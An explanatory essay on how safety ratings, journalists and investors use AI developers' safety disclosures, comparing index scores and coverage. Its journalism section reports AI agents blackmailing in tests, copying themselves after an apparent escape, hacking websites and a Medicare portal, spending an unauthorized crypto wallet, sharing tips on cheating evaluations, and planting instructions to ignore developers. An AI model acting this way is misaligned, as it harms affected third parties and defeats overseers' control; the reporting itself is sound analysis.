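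One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies.

The institute chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy or pays outsiders to find flaws in its models, and sorted them into six domains. It then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, safety frameworks, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, including their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

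Seven outside experts in AI and its governance graded the companies. Each covered only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave each company one grade per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade mainly on a company's test results while another gave more weight to who had checked them. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

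Anthropic came first, with these grades:

| Domain | Number of indicators | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The points follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on. The average is:

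(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. Rounding probably explains the gap, because the institute shows domain results only as letters and seems to round them down. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 earned an F, although it is much closer to the 0.7 of a D-. The same calculation gives too low a score for all nine companies, as rounding down would.

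Averaging by domain also gives some indicators more influence than others. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would count 2.5 times as much as each of the ten on information sharing. A rater who cared less about existential risk could reasonably have grouped the indicators differently and got different results from the same evidence.

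### What the reviewers found

No company scored above a C+, and three failed. Grades were lowest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+, and six companies got an F.

The reviewers noticed the revisions to safety frameworks and objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

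They also found gaps that would be hard to see from one company's documents alone. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to its own internal use of a model. It said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The disclosure brought OpenAI no obvious benefit, but it is useful because a model can cause harm inside a company before the public has access to it.

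### Other ratings and where they disagree

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

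SaferAI weights the criteria by importance and groups them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on these, so its overall score was:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34 percent

That was the highest of the twelve scores, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would still score only 51 percent, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. But the typical company could nearly triple its score by copying those commitments.

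The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure in general. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Many of these indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much water it used to train its model, have little to do with catastrophic risk. The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14.

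| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework score | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 35 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | No framework | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | No framework | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No framework | 32 |
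| Mistral | F (0.33) | No framework | 18 |

Anthropic leads this group in all three ratings. OpenAI ranks above Google in the two safety ratings but below it in the transparency index. OpenAI discloses a fair amount about risks and safeguards, but the index also has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, and OpenAI scored at most three points on those.

DeepSeek, by contrast, fails the Safety Index but narrowly beats Meta on transparency, partly because it disclosed its training hardware and how long training took. This information helps researchers, but a worried reader couldn't learn from it whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

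The two projects also rank Meta and Google differently. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher because its framework describes specific threat scenarios and firmer plans for monitoring models after release, while Google's relies more on discretionary language. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent on a broader assessment that included research and model cards. SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to matter much, but the contrast with AI Lab Watch shows how much a rating depends on which documents the rater reads.

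Agreement between raters can also be misleading. The Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers do the grading. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI first, which isn't very surprising given this overlap and doesn't amount to two independent findings.

### Do the grades measure safety?

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can earn a good framework score by making careful promises, whether or not it keeps them. Their criteria would reward a company for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold were too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They also note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

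The raters reply that frameworks exist to let outsiders hold companies to account, so a company that doesn't disclose its good practices deserves a low score. This is a fair defence of the score as a rating of frameworks, but people who see only "Anthropic, 34 percent" may well think it measures how safe the company is.

The Safety Index partly avoids this problem by grading outcomes as well as documents. Its current harms domain covers performance on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. xAI got an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume their official reports are true.

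A related weakness of the transparency index is that scores depend on how much effort a company puts into the rating. Companies could report on all 100 indicators themselves or leave the researchers to search for the information. Those that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high. Companies could also respond to their initial scores with corrections and new information, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. These higher scores partly reflect real disclosure, since companies published information that outsiders could not have known. But a company whose policy team was too busy to take part fully could look more secretive than it is.

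The researchers can also miss information that is already public. For the six companies that didn't write reports, Wan and colleagues searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its work. Ordinary readers probably miss much more than these specialists, who were looking for particular facts.

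### Judgement, timing and politics

The transparency index provides the easiest measure of how much a grade depends on the grader. Two people independently made each of its 1,300 scoring decisions and agreed on 89.4 percent of them, compared with about half if each had awarded 41 percent of the points at random. They disagreed on the other 138, or nearly 11 per company, and only 11 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI. The scorers settled their disagreements by discussion, but small gaps in the ranking still don't mean much.

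Nobody can do the same calculation for the Safety Index, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. But one reviewer's opinion could affect OpenAI's overall grade, since OpenAI has 2.28 points and a C+ requires 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024, which would probably be enough for a C+. With fewer reviewers per domain, each opinion would count for more.

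The institute's report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade. The scorecard shows a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, while the text describes OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C+. The numerical scores are more informative than the letters here, but even they are probably not enough to show that OpenAI got worse.

The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and treating companies consistently. SaferAI addresses this by publishing a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage. That approach seems better, although few people will check over 100,000 words of explanation.

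Scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's study assesses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The December 2025 transparency index covers models that companies had chosen as flagships by May of that year. The Safety Index is more current, but OpenAI previewed a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, between the index's evidence cut-off and its publication. A grade is most useful as a record of how a company behaved over the preceding months, and a buyer choosing a model today would need to look at newer documents.

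Raters also have views about what AI companies should do. The Future of Life Institute lists the Safety Index on its website beside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators on information sharing equally, these two could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14 points, which is small but about seven times the additional points OpenAI needed for a C+.

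The institute's main safeguard is that outside experts assign the grades. It says it chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, but they still have opinions on AI safety. For example, Sneha Revanur, one of the seven, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. That doesn't make her grades wrong, and a panel without such opinions would be hard to assemble. Publishing each expert's grades would let readers judge for themselves.

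The other raters also have ties to AI companies. SaferAI discloses in a footnote that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in its ranking. One of the lead researchers on the transparency index took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says that it had already finalised all the scores and that a colleague reviewed his work.

Indicators can unintentionally favour companies from some countries. American developers publish many voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, including drafts not yet in force. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation for this reason. All three Chinese companies still did badly, and reviewers criticised them for relying on the government instead of developing their own plans for extreme risks.

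### Whether ratings change what companies do

The strongest evidence of influence comes from the second edition of the transparency index, in 2024. The first edition, in 2023, was based only on public information, and the average score was 37 out of 100. For the second, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, these companies published new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half their points from new disclosures.

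The companies wrote these reports for the index, so a new law or a coincidence can't easily explain them. In 2025 almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the raters had supplied. The companies not only read the criteria but also published documents in response. This account comes from the raters, who have an interest in showing that their work matters, but they have published the companies' reports.

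Some of the new information was fairly trivial. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Disclosures about security are more relevant to safety. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing to show they were keeping that commitment. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit their project with some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend, and a company can describe its security without improving it.

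Cooperation has since declined. Only seven companies wrote reports in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of contacted companies agreed to take part, down from 74 percent the year before. One company that refused said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

The average score also fell from 58 to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a real decline but notes that the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new, so the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how companies' behaviour changed. Individual reversals are better evidence. OpenAI named the company supplying its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Any pressure from bad ratings wasn't enough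 to prevent these reversals.

Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 31 | -23 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | -13 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |

The companies that started lowest improved most. Poor scores may have embarrassed them into disclosing more, but extreme scores also tend to move towards the middle when luck plays a part, and the first set of indicators may have suited Meta better than the later ones. AI21's rise of 41 points is hard to attribute to luck, although it too wrote its own report in 2025, whereas the researchers had compiled the 2023 one.

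Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to aim for the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. If this is right, ratings could help bring the worst companies up to the average but would do less to improve the best.

xAI is a counterexample even to that modest claim. It had answered the Safety Index's previous survey and received a D. In 2026 it didn't answer, and it fell to an F. A bad grade can evidently also lead a company to stop cooperating, though xAI may have had other reasons.

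The Safety Index may have had more influence on Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. However, the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, observes that Meta and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to AI risk after a leadership reshuffle. Either the deadlines or the change in attitude could explain the new framework at least as well as a D grade could.

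### Who uses the grades

Journalists are the easiest users to find. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered its winter 2025 edition. The news agency AFP covered the summer 2026 edition in a story published by Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). SaferAI's ratings also received news coverage, including Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). This coverage brings the grades to many people who would never open a system card, but it isn't evidence that the grades changed any of their decisions.

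*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWeek, calls the index more useful as a "vendor-governance benchmark" than as a ranking of products. A company could use it that way when choosing a supplier, but the article's recommendation isn't evidence that any company has.

There is more evidence that developers read these ratings. When the transparency researchers sent companies their initial scores in 2025, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and many arranged meetings to discuss the results. Other raters also use these projects' work. The Safety Index draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and on SaferAI's criteria.

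There is also some evidence that lawmakers use these ratings. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 transparency index contributed to the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. Influence on legislation matters more than a newspaper story because a legal requirement applies even to companies that ignore their grades.

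It is harder to tell whether legislators needed the scores or mainly the expertise of the people who produced them. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the transparency index, also co-wrote the EU's code of practice for AI developers and the expert report that California's SB 53 drew on. The EU has also influenced the index, whose researchers deliberately matched their 2025 indicators on training data to a template from the EU's AI Office.

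## Journalists

Reporters bring safety disclosures to a much wider public than raters and watchdog groups can reach. They are good at finding strange behaviour in system cards. In September 2026, their stories helped push OpenAI to disclose incidents it had kept private. But people who read only the headlines often learn what a model did without learning what the test involved.

### The blackmail test and its headlines

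On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. Willison quoted from section 4.1.1.2, "Opportunistic blackmail". Anthropic's testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, the testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

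The testers set up the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It tried blackmail in 84 percent of runs when the emails said the new system would share the model's values, and more often when they implied it wouldn't. The result shows how the model tends to behave in that situation, but not how often the situation would arise in ordinary use.

News outlets were covering the story by the next day. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented blackmail only as something the model was able to do. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* presented the test result as a prediction about the reader. The Decoder, a specialist AI news site, wrote in its headline that Claude "blackmailed an engineer", as if the engineer were real. PC Gamer put the 84 percent figure in its headline but said only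 later in the article that it "requires context".

The articles were mostly better than their headlines. Entrepreneur explained that the company was fictional, and eWeek described the emails as synthetic. Quartz quoted Anthropic's statement that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself, which kept the important qualification "can be made to". A journalist who quotes the card that closely, or includes part of the prompt, has probably opened it or copied from someone who did.

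Axios also reported that Anthropic had for the first time classified a model as Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, largely because the model might help people make nuclear or biological weapons, and had added safeguards as a result. This was arguably the more important finding, but none of these headlines mentioned the classification, which is harder to explain than blackmail.

Anthropic's explanations were also less interesting than the behaviour they explained. In another test, which made it appear that Opus 4 had escaped from Anthropic's servers, the model began making backups of itself. The Decoder introduced this as Opus 4 showing "a mind of its own". Willison quoted a passage in which Anthropic suggested that a model in that position continues an escape already under way because it defers too much to its user, in this case an earlier copy of itself. Excessive deference is still worrying,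 but it needs a different fix from a drive to survive.

Fortune (2025) fairly described the blackmail test as "fictional and highly contrived", but accepted that it showed the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning. Such a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but its purpose is to find bad behaviour before an AI agent with real email access encounters a similar situation.

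Anthropic gave a fuller answer in June 2025 with a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The study is a good response to the claim that Claude was unusually dangerous, but a weaker response to the complaint about contrivance, because the new scenarios were artificial too.

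### Stories that begin outside the company

Reporters found the blackmail test in a document that Anthropic chose to publish, but several of the biggest stories of 2026 started with people outside the developer involved.

In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face made the hack public (Smalley and Greig 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). People familiar with the investigation later told reporters that OpenAI hadn't noticed the hack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

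Another incident had already happened by then without the public knowing. OpenAI's agents had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. SiliconANGLE dates their first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

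The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, pieced this together from the wiki's records. They attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents and found that roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Reuters then reported that unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, which the records couldn't show. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity.

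OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in publications such as system cards. Under that policy, someone whose website the agents had taken over might have to wait for the next system card to find out why, and the card might not mention the takeover.

The story also gave politicians information they had asked for but not received. Representative Pat Ryan wrote that after the Hugging Face hack, he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. OpenAI now said that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such incidents. This is fairly strong evidence that outside reporting changed a developer's conduct, though the hack had already put the company under pressure.

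### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI announced the framework on 16 September, along with six new incidents, and gave Axios an interview. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, who said the company was disclosing the cases voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed. OpenAI promised to report straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties, which people outside the company most need to know about, would take longer.

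A briefing lets a developer choose the timing and put its explanation first. Fried and Sabin printed OpenAI's explanation but also reported that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, and Chen partly agreed.

A briefing can also reach the public before any document is available. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused training of its upcoming model, Astra, for two weeks. Mowshowitz relayed the exchange to his own readers.

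Journalists wrote quite different stories about the six cases. Axios reported that an unreleased model had inserted instructions into its summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and that OpenAI had found 27 affected summaries. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) used a more dramatic phrase in the headline, about a model removing the "obligation to be subservient". The headline of the Associated Press story, which ABC News carried as *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), also said that OpenAI "vows to track it more closely".

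By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the latest four happened in June, and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. The company labelled two of the four "critical". In one, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI didn't name the website, and did not immediately reply when Fortune asked for the name.

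In another of the four, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from the wallet to finish a task. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

The most recent of the 19 cases took place on 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days, much faster than it published the June cases. This suggests that the new process made some difference. OpenAI's page is still a better source for the full history than the coverage, since Axios dated the earliest of the first six cases to October 2025, while Fortune dated the earliest of all 19 to January.

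### The Medicare breach

One of the June incidents became a diplomatic problem. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it read public and non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no sign of access to patient records.

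Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. This table counts days from the breach.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who knew | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, apparently | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team, by this date at the latest | 54 |
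| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 92 |
| 24 September | The public | 97 |

OpenAI held the information for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. It later said it had wanted to give a full account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent the news to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The government took another nine days to get the message to the prime minister's office.

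Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach at the United Nations in New York. He had told Altman that the company took "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. Neither the government nor OpenAI told the public for two weeks, though both evidently cared about who would do so first. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

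Officials had already been reading what OpenAI published. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber intelligence agency, issued a notice about the risks of AI agents in response to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack. The notice didn't mention that an agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the break-in.

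After the announcement, the directorate investigated the breach and the government set up a task force and a rapid review. Information Age reports that the incident has also strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation the government plans to introduce in 2027. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI also said it would send its chief strategy officer to appear before parliament.

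Journalists' main contribution to this episode came after it began, when they obtained the email and worked out who had known what. It did not start with a reporter reading a system card. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises Guardian reporting that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived. Without that reporting, the public would have heard Albanese complain about OpenAI's delay but would not have known about the government's own delay.

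### What reporters use and what they pass over

The stories that spread most widely tend to feature a person, or a model that sounds like one. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* took its headline from the sign-off in OpenAI's email about the breach, "Best". The sign-off was tactless, but it mattered much less than which inbox the email went to.

Disputes also attract coverage, because an accusation and a denial give a reporter two sides to quote. The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex both suited this format. An edited threshold rarely attracts coverage until somebody objects. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about competitors, but OpenAI had listed that change itself. An unlisted change is harder to find, and the story would probably be about a deleted sentence.

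Weak test methods have a similar problem. The miscounted survey answer that METR found in Anthropic's February report is unlikely to make the front page. But reporters can explain such flaws. In her October story, Forlini explained that the AI model grading the agent that took the hospital data had marked some of the agent's answers correct. She quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to explain that this matters because training can teach a model to cheat if the grader rewards cheating it doesn't detect. It probably helped that she could tie the explanation to a striking incident.

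A company's own labels may also influence coverage. Fortune's summary of the October disclosures leads with the two cases that OpenAI marked "critical". A severity label helps reporters decide quickly what to emphasize, as the figures in the pollution inventory did, but OpenAI decides for itself which incidents are critical.

These examples are too few to show how often reporters ignore a changed threshold or a weak test. A content analysis would need to start from the documents and count what reporters left out, because articles contain only what reporters used.

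Specialist outlets differ from general ones less in their headlines than in the extra work they do later. The Decoder's headline on the blackmail test was no more careful than eWeek's, and PC Gamer, which mostly covers video games, warned its readers about the 84 percent figure. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, published its timeline more than two months after the Medicare story broke, when most general outlets had presumably stopped covering it.

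General reporters can draw on outside experts. Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* gave Australian newsrooms experts' comments on the Hugging Face hack to quote in their stories. This should make errors less likely, but the comments responded to an incident already in the news, so they wouldn't help a reporter notice a finding that everyone else had missed.

### Whether coverage punishes candour

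The blackmail story gives developers a reason to disclose less. Anthropic ran an extreme test, published the result and got a week of headlines about its model threatening people. Developers that ran no such test, or didn't publish the result, gave reporters nothing to quote. Anthropic later tested its competitors' models and found that several behaved in much the same way.

However, some journalists and bloggers credit developers for disclosure. Fortune's article on the blackmail test noted that Anthropic had released a full safety report with its models, unlike some other leading companies. When OpenAI described alignment problems that had led it to pause an internal deployment, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had "done a good thing" by telling people in detail, though he argued that the underlying problem remained serious. Such credit probably reaches fewer people than a headline about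 blackmail.

Coverage of OpenAI in September 2026 allows a rough comparison of how journalists treat disclosure and concealment. OpenAI disclosed six incidents itself, and the Associated Press described it in a headline as "flagging" a problem. Researchers and Reuters exposed the wiki incident, and Fortune ran a headline saying that OpenAI "stayed quiet about it for weeks". The Medicare coverage was also largely about delay. This fits the idea that concealment hurts a company more than disclosure does. But reporters might have treated the wiki and Medicare incidents more harshly anyway, because those incidents involved other people's systems, while most of the six happened largely inside OpenAI.

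Even if concealment does cost more, it only costs anything when someone finds out. Suppose the bad press from disclosing an incident costs a company *d*, the bad press from someone else exposing it costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. If the company cares only about its press coverage, it should disclose when

*d* < *p* × *e*, which means *p* > *d* ÷ *e*.

If exposure is three times as damaging as disclosure, the company should disclose anything with more than a one in three chance of becoming public. The wiki incident would easily have exceeded that threshold, since the agents were leaving thousands of edits on a public website under OpenAI's name. The 27 altered summaries probably wouldn't have, because outsiders had no way to see them. Fear of exposure therefore gives the developer the least reason to disclose results that only it can see, which include many of the findings in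 a system card.

OpenAI published the altered summaries anyway, so something other than the risk of exposure must sometimes matter. Chen said the company hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations, and a developer that reports early may have more say in those rules. Bad headlines don't seem to have made Anthropic publish less, since its card for Fable 5 was more than twice as long as the one for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A developer worried about headlines could still leave one embarrassing test out of a card that long without anyone outside the company knowing.

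## Investors and insurers

Investors and insurers show little sign of reading system cards, although they have a better reason to than most people because they can lose money if an AI developer misjudges a danger. In October 2026, however, people in both industries paid close attention to Anthropic's stock-market filing, which describes some of the same dangers in a format they already use.

Investors' options depend on the kind of stake they hold. Shareholders of listed companies, such as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, can sell their shares or vote at the annual meeting. Private backers, who fund a company before it lists, usually find their shares harder to sell, but they can question its managers directly. Buyers in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, rely mainly on the company's prospectus.

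### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in the United States can ask a company to do something by putting a proposal to a vote. The result usually isn't binding, though a board would find it hard to ignore a large vote in favour. Most proposals about AI have received only a small share of the vote.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% |
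| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal duty for the board's audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Outside assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | About 10% |
| Amazon, an earlier meeting | Committee of independent directors on AI risks | 10% |

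The 2025 Alphabet figure comes from a database run by PRI, an investor network. Barchart reported the Meta result, and Actuarial Post reported the Amazon result in *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI*. Microsoft's shareholders normally vote in December, so figures from the spring season don't include the company.

The percentages understate support among ordinary shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, according to UAO Research (2026). If he opposed the data proposal and everyone else voted, the 10 percent in favour amounted to about 26 percent of the votes he doesn't control. The proposal would still have failed if all of those votes had supported it.

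Most of these proposals concern privacy, misinformation or human rights, which safety frameworks barely cover, and they rely on other kinds of evidence. The data proposal in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* cites a Harvard Business Review article, a Federal Trade Commission post and a Pew survey in its notes. The misinformation proposal, also in the PRI database, quotes a PC Magazine reviewer and tests by NewsGuard, which rates news sources. It also questions whether Google's policy guidelines for generative AI work, but those guidelines are not a safety framework or a system card. No AI proposal at these companies is known to cite either type of document.

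Of the six proposals, the one on formal oversight was the closest in subject to a safety framework, and it received the least support. Its sponsors argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that good AI governance would make harm less likely and reduce the eventual cost of remedying it.

Companies usually recommend voting against shareholder proposals. Alphabet did so for three AI proposals in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). When investors asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026 how they would meet their climate commitments given AI's demand for energy, the companies argued that they already made relevant disclosures (Insurance Journal, 2026). A developer with a 200-page system card could give the same answer to a safety proposal.

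Amazon has also kept proposals off the ballot. In 2025 it asked the SEC to let it exclude twelve. SEC staff agreed on five, and four eventually went to a vote. The SEC did not review such requests in 2026, and none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. According to one PRI entry for Amazon, the company discloses so little about how its AI is used that investors can't tell whether those uses match its commitments.

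### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted a spoof version warning that the company's products might cause civilisation to collapse. The real prospectus, which Anthropic published in a Form S-1 on 26 October 2026, gave an almost equally severe warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's section is more than twice as long as an average system card and would take over four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

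Some of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 overlap with its safety documents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An investor who wanted to know how Anthropic currently measures alignment would need to read a system card or risk report.

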